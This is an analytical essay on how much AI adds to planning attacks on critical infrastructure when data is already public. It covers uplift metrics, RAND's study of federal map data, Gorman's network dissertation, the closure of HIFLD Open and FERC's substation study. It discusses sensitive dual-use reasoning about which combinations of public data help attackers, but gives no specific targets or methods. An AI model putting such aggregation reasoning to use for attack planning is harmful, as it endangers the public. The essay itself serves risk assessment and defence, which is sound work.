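# How much AI adds to infrastructure attack planning when vulnerability data is already public

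## What "marginal uplift" means when the information is public

Critical infrastructure is the machinery, facilities and information systems that supply a country with electricity, water, communications and other essential services. Much information about it has been public for decades, including maps of networks, engineering studies of how they fail, and notices of flaws in the software they run. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from much of the same material. Someone planning an attack can already use the public record, so any help a model could give has to be measured against what that person could do without it. Marginal uplift is how much more the person can do when the model is added to everything else available to them.

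The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the usual US definition of the term to a law passed shortly after the September 11 attacks. The definition covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. A pumping station is therefore critical because of the consequences of losing it. Federal agencies now work with 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

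Much of this equipment depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps and breakers. A fault in OT can therefore have physical effects, such as changing the pressure in a water main. NIST, the US standards institute, gives industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples of OT, and notes that OT is present in all critical infrastructures.

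### What is public

Location data, such as a map of transmission lines, shows where infrastructure is and how it connects. Consequence analysis examines what would happen if particular parts of a system failed, such as how many people would lose power and for how long. A published software flaw is a notice that a particular product has a weakness, and owners need that notice to fix it.

US regulation treats a facility's location differently from an engineering study of it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) sets the rules for sensitive grid data, which the Commission withholds from the public but releases to vetted requesters. To count as critical energy infrastructure information, a document must contain specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could be useful in planning an attack,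 and it must do more than "simply give the general location" of a facility.

Judging which places on a list matter is hard, even for public authorities that have the list and no need to work in secret. The Department of Homeland Security's database of nationally important assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. The department's inspector general could not see why many of the entries were critical, and found no assurance that the database included the assets that truly were. The Congressional Research Service reports that in later rounds, several states said they lacked the expertise to model complex systems well enough to assess the likely consequences of a failure.

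The sheer number of software flaws is a problem. The main public catalogue, used by defenders everywhere, is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* gives its purpose as identifying, defining and cataloguing publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a running count by the research group Epoch AI, shows 17,223 new entries in November 2026, or about 570 a day, up from 3,009 in November 2025. The count jumped around April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws on its own. The catalogue covers all kinds of software, and an entry does not show whether a particular water utility runs the affected product.

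### The definition

Fix a person, a task, and a budget of time and money. Then:

marginal uplift = P(the person completes the task with public information and AI) − P(the same person completes it with public information alone)

P is probability. The subtracted term describes the counterfactual baseline, the situation an assessor compares the model with. The definition has to include the budget because a model that only saves time will give a large uplift over a weekend and perhaps none over ten years.

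A published biology study provides numbers for the formula. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had ordinary internet access with novices who could also use language models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with the models, an uplift of 12 percentage points. That made the assisted novices about 3.4 times as accurate. The study's headline figure is 4.16 times, apparently a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Readers who each see only one of these figures could form quite different impressions of the same experiment.

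*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as assisted performance divided by unassisted performance, rather than the difference between them. This ratio has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. It goes to infinity when the unassisted person could not do the task, which the authors treat as a sign of a new capability. Subtraction would make a move from zero to 1% look minor.

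For questions of harm, though, the difference between two risks is a better default measure than their ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ratios are also limited when the measure is a probability of success, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing studies to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. Anyone who already succeeds more than a fifth of the time can't reach that ratio. If a model took a skilled team from 30% to certainty, the ratio would be only 3.3.

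*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that *uplift* implies improvement, although a measured effect can be zero or negative. A model that confidently misleads someone has negative uplift under the formula above. The paper also finds that leading organisations use the term in conflicting ways. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI, when it has used the term at all, has meant the change in performance from one model version to the next.

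### Compared with what?

Even with the formula settled, the measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose that 10% of people can complete some task with a search engine, 18% can if they also have last year's AI models, and 20% can with a new model. The new model's uplift is ten points over search alone and two points over search plus older models. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what AI adds in general and the second measures what a single release adds. A company could release a series of models that each add only two points over the last while the total uplift over search alone kept growing.

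There is no agreed baseline for measuring uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues use open documents, search engines and commodity software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, and if so whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. If companies count the systems that competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

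Uplift concerns one person or one kind of person, while marginal risk is the increase in expected harm, across all actors, that a model or a publication causes relative to the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, then estimates how much their use adds. Uplift can be large without increasing marginal risk, because helping people who would never attack anything adds no attacks.

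### Public rules and a tax return

The baseline probability can be low even when all the information is public. An American freelancer preparing her own tax return, for example, can get the rules, forms and instructions free from the tax authority. She still has to discover that a rule about home offices exists and might apply to her, then work out how it interacts with her other deductions and in what order to apply them. Once she has a final number, she can't tell from the form whether it is right. She then has to sign, file and pay before the deadline.

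DAPLab's *TaxBench*, a benchmark under development at Columbia University, tests for this gap. An AI agent receives a fixed collection of official guidance, some of the taxpayer's facts and an empty workbook. It must get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer who answers only the specific question asked, so an agent that does not notice what is missing will never learn it. DAPLab tried nine models and reports that filing remains challenging, even though the agents had the rules throughout.

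A helper, human or machine, can supply four separate things here:

- finding the relevant information
- combining it, so that scattered rules and facts become one answer to one problem
- judging whether the answer is right
- acting on it

Making information public closes most of the finding gap. Some of it remains because people won't search for a rule they have never heard of, and publishing 570 new software flaws a day is of little use to someone reading them one at a time. The other three gaps stay open. The states that could not model their own infrastructure were limited by their ability to combine and judge information.

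The clearest account of how AI affects these gaps again comes from biology. Weapons-relevant information is already accessible on the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but AI systems let novices find it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone. This helps somewhat with finding information and more with combining it. On judgement, the report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It also notes that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates, and novices are the least able to notice these errors. The barriers to acting that some experts stress are equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures. AI agents can now operate specialised software, which narrows the acting gap much more for computer work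 than for physical work.

### Two starting positions

One view holds that a model which repeats public facts adds little. The best-known version comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much risk models with downloadable parameters add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. In their example, a model that provides biological information already on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. They could point to two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. A strength of this position is that it requires anyone who claims a danger to say what the person could have done without the model, which alarmed commentary often fails to do.

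*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts this more carefully, treating the added risk as minimal if an open model merely replicates *capabilities* that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. If a fact is public but using it takes years of training, a model that supplies that ability does not qualify for the exemption. The framework adds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines, so claims that a model adds little often lack supporting measurements.

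The opposing view is that cost, time and expertise were always bigger obstacles than secrecy, and that a model can reduce all three without revealing any secrets. Security specialists made this case to the news site Axios after a run of attacks on water systems, during which US officials also warned that an AI-written script was in use. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the specialists did not think AI was fundamentally changing how break-ins happen. Diana Kelley of Noma Security said that it lowers the "time, cost, and expertise needed to take advantage of weaknesses that already exist." Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might previously have had to obtain specialised equipment or pore over technical manuals. Both work for companies that sell security, and neither offered a measurement. Sabin also notes that the disruption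 so far appeared limited.

Both camps can accept a point Kapoor and colleagues make in a footnote, that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack. One camp can conclude that a model that supplies information will not matter much, and the other that the barrier was expertise, which the model now supplies too. Which conclusion is right depends on how much the model can do beyond finding information. The sceptical reading was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but the evidence in biology has since changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the older null results as outdated, with small and possibly unrepresentative samples, and cites a later study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks compared with the internet alone. That finding may not carry over to power grids and water systems, because attackers face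 different obstacles there.

Marginal uplift also varies from person to person, and the report describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices. A state-backed team that has studied industrial controllers for years starts from a high baseline, so a model might save it months of work but barely change its chance of success. A novice starts near zero and may stay there if the obstacle is carrying out the attack.

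## Deciding whether a public map helps an attacker

Marginal uplift can be defined for a map in the same way as for an AI model. It is the difference between what an attacker could do with everything public and what the same attacker could do if one dataset were missing. US officials had to judge this quickly after September 11, 2001, when federal agencies removed maps and databases from their websites and from public libraries with little guidance about what was worth removing.

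The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the US military and intelligence services, commissioned a RAND study of how much public data of this kind could help an attacker. The agency's partner in the study was the US Geological Survey, the civilian mapping agency. *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) compared what attackers would need with what the government was giving out, and turned the comparison into a procedure for officials.

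### What RAND counted

One team worked through hypothetical attacks to learn what information a planner would want, and RAND kept those cases out of the public version. A second team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies, that gave out geospatial information. RAND used that term for any information tied to a place, including coordinates, charts, aerial photographs and written descriptions of a facility's location. RAND picked 629 datasets from these sources for closer study.

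The researchers chose the 629 because they looked most likely to hold something sensitive, so the percentages below probably overstate the problem for federal data as a whole.

| RAND's assessment | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant to an attacker at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful, after targeting experts rated them | 36 | 6% |
| Useful and also hard to get elsewhere | 4 | under 1% |
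| Necessary for an attack | 0 | 0% |

The biggest drop is between the first two rows. RAND's mapping experts flagged the 493 datasets before talking to the targeting experts, and flagged most of them only because the data gave the location of some site. The targeting experts then rated the same datasets against what a planner would need, which eliminated most of them. An agency that asks only its own data staff which files mention critical sites should expect a count closer to 493 than to 36.

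RAND also searched more than 2,000 other websites for equivalents outside the federal government. It identified over 300 sources, run by companies, universities, state and local governments, campaign groups, foreign bodies and hobbyists. Many had the same information as the federal datasets, or better. The researchers did not try to find every source, but a longer search could only have found more equivalents, which would have lowered the count of four.

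The researchers' main finding was that public federal data seldom gives an attacker anything both useful and hard to get elsewhere. Information for choosing and locating a target was abundant, but the detailed, current information needed to plan an attack was scarce, partly because agencies had withheld most of it even before 2001. The researchers said they could not conclude whether federal data gave attackers any special benefit.

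RAND's researchers identified 39 datasets that agencies had taken down or put behind passwords since the attacks. The four useful and unique datasets were among them, but none of the other 35 reached a middling rating, so by this measure about nine in ten withdrawals had added little security. RAND said the withdrawals may have been prudent at the time and suggested that the agencies review them. Some of this rests on thin evidence, because the passwords kept the researchers from opening two of the four datasets that mattered most.

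### The three filters

RAND's procedure applies three tests to a dataset in a fixed order: whether it is useful to an attacker, whether it is hard to replace with other sources, and whether restricting it would do society more good than harm. Only a dataset that is both useful and hard to replace reaches the third test.

To judge usefulness, the official asks whether the information would help someone choose or locate a target, or plan an attack on one. An old record may still give a correct location without being a guide to current security arrangements. RAND's raters used a five-step scale. The top step meant an attack could not go ahead without the information, and the next meant the information could help but was not necessary.

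No dataset counted as necessary, the top step, partly because of how RAND defined that step. RAND stresses that attackers are flexible and, if one piece of information is missing, can look for it elsewhere, change the plan or pick another target. Hardly any single dataset could be indispensable to such an attacker, so the finding that 36 datasets were useful is more informative than the finding that none was necessary.

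**Uniqueness.** The official then asks whether an attacker could get the same thing from somewhere else. RAND counted other datasets as alternatives, and also trade journals, textbooks and simply going to look. The more alternatives the raters found, the less significant they judged the dataset. This is a marginal test, which can be written in the form used for AI uplift:

value of withholding = P(attack succeeds, given all public sources) − P(attack succeeds, given all public sources except this one)

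A public dataset gives an attacker no extra help if another source has the same content, however alarming the dataset looks by itself. RAND warned that restricting such data tends to create "a false sense of security" and to draw money away from measures that would work. Kapoor and colleagues made essentially the same argument about open AI models twenty years later.

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical releases compiled by the Environmental Protection Agency, shows how the ratings worked. RAND's targeting experts rated its usefulness as low because it was neither current nor specific enough for planning an attack. There were also many alternative sources, since companies that report to the register also report to the states, which publish their own versions. Federal law requires publication in any case. Withdrawing the federal copy would not have hindered an attacker,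 but it would have made it harder for residents to learn what a nearby plant emits.

A marginal test has a weakness when several publishers hold the same information. Suppose a federal agency and a state publish identical maps. Officials at each see the other's copy and conclude that restricting their own would be pointless. Each is right, so the map stays public, even though they could have withdrawn it together. In its study, RAND found a one-sided version of this problem, where a federal agency withdrew a dataset but a few states kept publishing the same information. Its recommendation of common guidance across all levels of government is partly a response to this problem.

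Many commercial and local maps began as federal ones, so restricting the federal source might eventually make the alternatives unavailable too. RAND thought this could matter for new or regularly updated data, but that it was too late for maps already in wide circulation.

For the few datasets that remain, the official weighs how much restricting the data would improve security against the uses that would be lost. Some of those uses involve safety. Boats need charts of offshore structures to avoid hitting them, and emergency crews need to know what is stored at a burning site. Researchers, planners and businesses rely on the same data, and some laws give residents a right to it.

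RAND had been asked to quantify this and found that hardly anyone had worked out how. The closest research was on whether mapping software pays for itself. Across 62 federal case studies from the early 1990s, benefits ran from 1.2 to 5.6 times costs, counting only savings on work that agencies already did. Those figures do not measure the value of keeping a particular dataset open. RAND still advised that senior officials make the judgement explicitly, in words if not in numbers, because the interested parties on each side had reason to exaggerate.

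An agency can also restrict data without removing it, by blurring the detail, dropping a sensitive field, delaying publication, or releasing the data only to people who identify themselves and explain why they need it. Archaeologists already worked under this last kind of rule for the locations of dig sites, and the rules for sensitive grid data are similar.

State and federal officials told the researchers that some colleagues wanted to restrict data to protect public confidence, even where release posed no measurable risk. The three filters don't cover this motive, so an official who applies them all and finds no case for restriction may still want the map taken down.

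In 2005 the Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping across federal agencies, issued guidelines built on much the same questions. An official asks whether the data would help someone select a target or plan an attack, whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether the security risk of release outweighs the benefit. Before any of these, the official asks whether their own organisation created the data. If it didn't, the decision belongs to the organisation that did. That rule partly solves the problem of duplicate publishers, at least among those willing to follow it.

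### Records that matter only in combination

RAND left aggregation out of its scope. Aggregation means combining public records from different sources, each harmless on its own, into new information that may be more sensitive than any of them.

RAND's procedure can miss public records that help an attacker only in combination. Suppose two records, A and B, are each useless to an attacker alone but together reveal a weak point. Officials apply the usefulness filter first, and to one record at a time, so they would reject both A and B at that stage. The uniqueness filter could detect the problem, because removing either record while the other stayed public would leave the weak point hidden, but neither record gets that far.

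The RAND researchers acknowledged this gap, noting that they had judged the value of different kinds of information "on a discrete basis" and that a piece could be more useful to someone adept at combining it with others. Their results also suggested that combining data matters. About 40% of the datasets with low or medium significance, the only ones with any notable significance, were tools that brought several kinds of data together so that a user could compare sites. RAND thought such tools might help an attacker choose among targets, but that anyone could reproduce most of them with some simple analysis, and that the evidence for attackers seeking out the best possible target was not compelling.

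Dave McCurdy, a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters in 2003 that pieces of public information might have great impact if someone with the ability merged them. Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much* quotes him as saying, "Taken separately, they may not mean much". He compared the information to an aircraft, whose parts many people understand but few could assemble. He did not think the problem could be resolved.

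### Sean Gorman's dissertation

The student in that headline was Sean Gorman, a 29-year-old doctoral candidate at George Mason University in Virginia. He began studying the physical connections of the internet as a master's student in 1997, because he was interested in who was connected and how that affected local economies. By 2003 he had mapped the country's fibre-optic network and the businesses and industries that depended on it, and was using mathematical models to look for its critical links. His professor had called the dissertation "tedious and unimportant", according to a Washington Post report by Blumenfeld (2003).

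Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's head of cyberterrorism policy, said that Gorman should hand in his work and get his grade, and that he and his professor should then burn it. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called it a "cookbook" for exploiting the country's vulnerabilities and recommended against distributing it openly. When Gorman and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, showed it to technology chiefs from large financial firms, the executives suggested that the pair should not be allowed to leave the building with the laptop.

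Others disagreed. Michael Vatis, who had founded the federal centre for infrastructure protection, acknowledged that the time between exposing a weakness and fixing it was dangerous, but he did not believe obscurity was a winning strategy. Some argued that publication would force companies to make repairs. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WNYC Studios that Gorman had compiled information that was already public, and that an attacker would not need a doctoral thesis to find a vulnerability.

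Aftergood also pointed out that the government could not legally classify the dissertation. Classification covers government information, and the only private work the state can seize is work on nuclear weapons. The government therefore had to rely on persuasion, and the university was hoping for federal funding. Blumenfeld quotes Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, who described research money as an incentive for silence and said an outright order would be unconstitutional.

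The university imposed its own rules. Gorman worked in a locked laboratory that only he, Schintler and one colleague could enter, and they took out their own rubbish. When a computer failed, they froze the hard drive, smashed it and ran magnets over the pieces. The university decided that he would publish only the most general aspects of the work. George Mason University (2003) describes a calmer process, in which meetings with officials and companies from May 2002 onwards had produced guidelines on what to publish. Homeland Security's spokesman said that the research was worth doing and that the department was pleased the full study would stay private. In July 2003 Gorman was worrying about how to get an academic job on the strength of work he couldn't discuss. In August he expected to have enough non-sensitive material to finish his dissertation and graduate.

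The Post and Fox News both reported that all his material came from the public internet, but the university's statement says that he and Schintler also used data bought from firms. Anyone with the money could presumably have bought the same data, but the difference matters for the baseline because "public" here included material that a search engine would not have returned.

Gorman's map is a nearly pure example of the aggregation objection. An official reviewing his sources one by one would probably have cleared them all, yet people whose job was to protect the network thought the finished map was dangerous. If they were right, a source-by-source review would have missed the danger.

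RAND could reasonably reply that the finished map should go through the filters as an item in its own right. The map scores high on usefulness. RAND says that location data is mostly easy to come by, except when it reveals vulnerabilities that are not obvious or widely known, such as a choke point in a telecommunications network. The map also scores high on uniqueness if nobody else had done the work, although Aftergood doubted that it was as novel as the coverage implied. The result on benefits and costs is mixed. The financial executives learned from Gorman's presentation how much their systems depended on one another, and decided to hold a joint exercise with the telecommunications industry, but that benefit came from a private briefing and didn't require publishing the details. Applying the filters therefore favors withholding the detailed findings, releasing the methods and leaving the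 source data alone. George Mason did roughly that before RAND's study came out.

The reply works only for aggregates that somebody intends to publish. Gorman and Schintler brought their results to officials, who could then object, but an attacker who combined the same records in private would not have submitted them for review. RAND answers that case less directly, arguing that attackers tend to settle for a target that is good enough and so gain little from an elaborate search for the best one. This is plausible for a group that wants attention, but less convincing for an attacker whose whole aim is to make one failure spread through a network, since that depends on picking the right place.

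Withholding the finished map offers protection only while the work is hard to repeat. Gorman's project grew over more than five years, with the help of a supervisor, a colleague, purchased data and some mathematics. If software can combine the data, that protection weakens. Officials should then ask whether someone could produce an equivalent map from public records with current tools in a reasonable time, not just whether one has already been published. Each improvement in those tools makes the finished map easier to reproduce and weakens the case for withholding it. It also makes the underlying records more sensitive, even though their contents haven't changed. An agency might respond by restricting the records, but there are thousands of them, most have legitimate users, and restricting each one would bring the social harms that RAND could not quantify.

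The same filters apply to an AI model. It is useful because it combines public records, but that help is unique only if the person couldn't have produced the same result with ordinary mapping software and some training. A geographer like Gorman may be able to do that, but someone without his skills may not. How much of this work today's models can do has to be measured, because a map can look finished without being accurate. RAND observed that public location data is often old or imprecise, and that a careful planner would have to check it and gather a good deal more. Software that merges these records also merges their errors, so a person who can't tell a real weak point from a data error gains less than the map suggests.

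### HIFLD Open

In the second case, the government aggregated the data. After the 2001 attacks, federal, state and local agencies found that their maps did not match. Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data* describes early exercises in which two agencies' maps placed the same power plant a mile apart. Officials, military officers and contractors started to assemble one agreed set of infrastructure layers (a layer is a single mapped category, such as hospitals or fire stations). The collection became Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD), which partners received for years on DVDs sent by post.

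In February 2016 the Department of Homeland Security put a large part of the collection online for public viewing and download, as HIFLD Open. The portal began with 274 datasets, according to *Department of Homeland Security Makes Infrastructure Data More Readily Available* (2016) by the NAPSG Foundation, a non-profit that promotes mapping in public safety. ExecutiveGov's *DHS to Open Up Geodata on Critical US Facilities* gives the aim as helping organisations and citizens prepare for attacks. The department kept commercially licensed layers and those marked for official use on a separate portal, HIFLD Secure, for approved users.

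The department closed the HIFLD Open portal on 26 August 2025. NAPSG Foundation's *News & Notes* (2025) had carried the announcement in June, when the deadline was the end of September, but the department later brought it forward. Layers that existed only on HIFLD Open were to move to HIFLD Secure, and users would have to get the others from the agencies that produced them. Project Geospatial reports that the department's explanation was that hosting public data for community preparedness, resilience and research was no longer a priority for its mission. In that explanation, the department did not say that the data had become dangerous or that anyone had misused it.

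Emergency managers used the portal routinely. NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025), the slides from a webinar held a month after the closure, includes accounts from two of them. New Orleans's mapping staff used the layers in their base maps, to check their own records for errors, and to see beyond parish boundaries, because hurricanes and floods cross them. Oregon's emergency management department used the layers in the map that its staff watch during an incident.

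After the closure, Oregon's coordinator, Daniel Stoelb, worked through a federal spreadsheet that listed what would happen to each old layer. Some had another source, some would no longer be maintained, and some would be available only through the restricted portal. His office set aside layers with nothing in Oregon, traced new locations for the rest, and asked state agencies whether they had better data, as local sources sometimes do. Stoelb said HIFLD is still here, "just in a different way".

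According to the same slides, most of the open layers were still available from the agencies that had originally supplied them. The slides identify a slower risk, that the layers would be "more brittle" without a central department to look after them, at a time when agencies were losing staff and contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* similarly lists HIFLD Open as a discontinued tool, separately from datasets that the government had stopped collecting. In Project Geospatial's account, Bill Dollins, a contractor who worked on HIFLD from its early days, says the open portal was always "nice to have" for the core security mission, which continues on the restricted side.

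A layer that its source agency still publishes fails RAND's uniqueness test, so closing the portal only deprives an attacker of a convenient copy. Restricting a layer that existed only on HIFLD Open could have some effect, provided that no company or state publishes an equivalent. Even then, an official would have to show that the layer was useful to an attacker, and RAND's results suggest that few are. The harm from the restrictions is easier to see. Small towns, researchers and planners who don't qualify for access lose the data, and emergency staff now spend time searching for it.

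The whole collection could arguably be treated as a single item, as with Gorman's map. HIFLD Open was designed to bring together hundreds of layers in common formats, and breaking it up made them harder to combine. But Gorman's critics were alarmed by his analysis of which parts mattered most, and HIFLD Open held mainly location data, without such an analysis. A nationwide map of hospitals and roads saves an attacker some work but does not show which of them matter most.

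Any security that the break-up of HIFLD Open gave to the layers still public comes from the work a user must now do to find each layer, convert it and fit it to the others. Software that can search agency websites and reconcile file formats removes much of that work, for attackers and county emergency planners alike. An AI model would have shown less uplift on this task when tested against a baseline that still included HIFLD Open than when tested after the closure, because people without AI could have used the portal to avoid part of the work.

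The planner would still be missing Homeland Security's quality review, which software does not easily replace. The department reviewed new and updated layers so that everyone in a disaster worked from one version. When two agencies place the same hospital a mile apart, a program can merge the files, but it can't officially settle which location an ambulance crew should use. It also can't retrieve the layers that moved behind the login. Withholding those layers works as it always has, until somebody else publishes the same data.

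## When the analysis is more sensitive than the map

HIFLD Open mostly recorded where infrastructure was. In 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US power grid, produced a consequence analysis that identified the parts of the grid that mattered most. This was closer to what had alarmed Sean Gorman's critics. A newspaper obtained the results a year later, and officials spent the following months disagreeing about whether the analysis was secret, merely sensitive, or even correct.

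### The substation study

Early in 2013 Jon Wellinghoff, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), told his staff to identify the country's critical substations and simulate the effect of losing them. Substations are sites where power lines meet and transformers change the voltage. *Second Set of Responses of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, written for a Senate committee in 2014, lists 14 people on the study team, including managers and a contractor. The two team leaders and the contractor were electrical engineers with decades of experience. The team briefed Wellinghoff on 20 March 2013 and had finished a second presentation answering his follow-up questions by 12 April.

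Accounts of the purpose differ. FERC told the senators that Wellinghoff never stated one, though in April he implied that he wanted to share the results with the owners of the substations. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015), he told investigators that he had wanted to check two earlier reports, one by Congress's auditors in 1981 and one by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies. Both had found the federal government poorly prepared for a long power emergency caused by war, sabotage or terrorism. He thought FERC's modelling confirmed their findings because it showed that attacks on a few locations could significantly affect the grid.

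The National Research Council finished its report, *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System*, in 2007, but the public could not read it until 2012, after a long and contested classification review. FERC's study, by contrast, passed from engineers to outside audiences within months, with no review.

The engineers had not expected their results to be shared outside FERC. One senior official wrote that the analysis did not exist anywhere else and would be "a very nice road map" for someone planning attacks. A senior official also asked Wellinghoff to use generic simulations when he briefed outsiders. Wellinghoff refused because he wanted the companies that owned the equipment to see the real results and fix the problems. Between June and October 2013, he and his staff briefed utility executives, federal officials and congressional staff.

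FERC treated the material as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), its restricted category of grid data, so outsiders were supposed to sign non-disclosure agreements. FERC gave the inspectors 103 agreements signed by people from industry and three signed by federal agencies, but the inspectors found that some federal officials and congressional staff had seen the material without signing. Wellinghoff said he hadn't known about the agreements. Staff had labelled versions of the analysis inconsistently, and a portable device and a personal laptop holding parts of it had left the premises without authorisation.

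### What the Wall Street Journal published

In late January 2014, journalists began filing freedom of information requests for the study's method and the locations in it, which FERC refused. In February, the national press mentioned the analysis and attributed the information to Wellinghoff, who had stepped down the previous November. He told the inspectors that he had discussed the general nature of the vulnerabilities with at least one journalist, but denied releasing anything specific.

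The Wall Street Journal published its main article on 12 March 2014. According to Courthouse News, the article reported that the whole country could lose power if saboteurs disabled nine of its 55,000 transmission substations in a coordinated attack. It did not name the substations, an omission that Cheryl LaFleur, FERC's acting chairwoman, called appropriate. But she also said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility" and gave a roadmap to people who meant harm.

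The figure of 55,000 is less certain than its repetition suggests. Courthouse News took it from the Journal, and the trade press used it too, but Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) gives 45,000. Neither source explains what it counted, and the total presumably depends on which voltages and owners are included. A large total makes the finding more striking but no more likely to be true. The discrepancy doesn't affect the claim, since nine is about 0.02% of either number.

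The Journal had also reviewed an email in which FERC's head of external affairs summarised the study for colleagues. In written questions to FERC, Senator Lisa Murkowski asked why that email was "significantly more dramatic" than the study. If her description was fair, the public may have received a stronger conclusion than the engineers had written.

### The argument over classification

FERC is an independent agency within the Department of Energy, whose inspector general opened a review in March 2014 and issued an urgent alert on 9 April. *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2014) reports that the department's experts confirmed that at least one presentation should have been classified when FERC staff created it. The inspector general told FERC to find and secure every copy, including those on laptops, phones and photocopiers.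 FERC moved the material into a locked room but waited until July to ask for a formal ruling.

On 11 August 2014, the Department of Energy ruled that the analysis was unclassified, contradicting the alert. The two experts behind the April warning agreed with the ruling after receiving more information from FERC. The department reasoned that the predicted consequences rested on "highly unlikely assumptions" that safety systems would all fail at the worst possible time and that nobody would be able to restore the lost equipment. Even then, it said, the grid would split into separate islands that still had power. It concluded that the loss of these substations could not reasonably be expected to damage national security.

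The DOE Office of Inspector General accepted this ruling in its final report, dated 30 January 2015, but was clearly uneasy about how FERC had obtained it. In 2013, FERC's staff had presented scenarios of a potentially devastating blackout to industry and government audiences. When they asked for the ruling in 2014, they described the same scenarios as hypothetical and based on public documents. The inspector general wrote that they had in effect discredited their own results. Each description was useful at the time, because an alarming study gives utilities a reason to spend money on protection, while a hypothetical one can stay unclassified and so is easy to share with them.

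The ruling did not affect the inspector general's criticism of the process. Officials had raised the possibility of classification at least four times between July 2013 and April 2014, but nobody obtained a decision for nearly a year, although an executive order requires one within 30 days. FERC could not classify information itself, and some of its staff doubted that the Department of Energy could classify FERC's work. The inspectors could not fully reconcile Wellinghoff's account with his staff's because his emails on the subject from October and November 2013 were missing. LaFleur explained to Kuckro (2015), in *FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*, that FERC had used three email systems that year with inconsistent backups.

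LaFleur also told Kuckro that "classification should have been considered and it wasn't considered". This is a weaker claim than the one in the April alert, and I think it is the one that holds up. An agency that fails to ask whether a document is secret has made a mistake, even if the document turns out not to be.

Nobody asked whether the results should be classified, partly because nobody wanted them to be. Specialists at FERC, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security told the inspectors that classification would stop them from sharing the results with utilities, whose staff mostly lacked security clearances. Wellinghoff said the same. The inspector general replied that the government already had a programme for clearing people in private companies and sharing classified information with them.

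### For and against publication

The case for disclosure is that quiet warnings had not worked. Government reports had discussed the problem since 1981, and in April 2013 gunmen disabled a substation in California, though operators rerouted the power and avoided a blackout. On 7 March 2014 FERC ordered the industry's standards body to draft mandatory physical security rules within 90 days. As Physics Today reported, the rules had to require owners to identify critical facilities, assess threats to them, and carry out plans to protect them.

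FERC gave the order five days before the Journal's main article, so the article can't have caused it. The February press coverage may have contributed, but so may the California attack, or the briefings Wellinghoff had been giving behind closed doors since the previous June. Those briefings weaken the case for publication, because they gave the findings to the people who could act on them without making the findings public.

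Critics of the article said it gave attackers a conclusion they could not easily have reached themselves. That is a strong objection to publishing the list of critical substations, which the Journal withheld, but a weaker one to publishing how many there were. A reader who learns that a small set of substations is critical still has to find out which ones, and the National Research Council's report had already described the general problem publicly. The number could still do harm by persuading someone that the search was worth starting. None of the officials who condemned the article offered a way to estimate that effect.

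Both sides' arguments also depended on the study being right. If the Department of Energy's ruling was correct, the study would have helped an attacker much less than LaFleur feared, and an exaggeration had frightened the public. If Wellinghoff was correct, the study was a strong reason both to protect substations and to guard the list. The day before the inspector general's report came out, he told Kuckro that he still disputed the view that such an attack was unlikely to succeed.

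### Public inputs, expert conclusion

Wellinghoff's main defence was that the analysis was unclassified because it drew on public sources. The DOE Office of Inspector General rejected that general principle because combining public information can produce a sensitive or even classified result. It found that FERC's staff did not seem to understand this.

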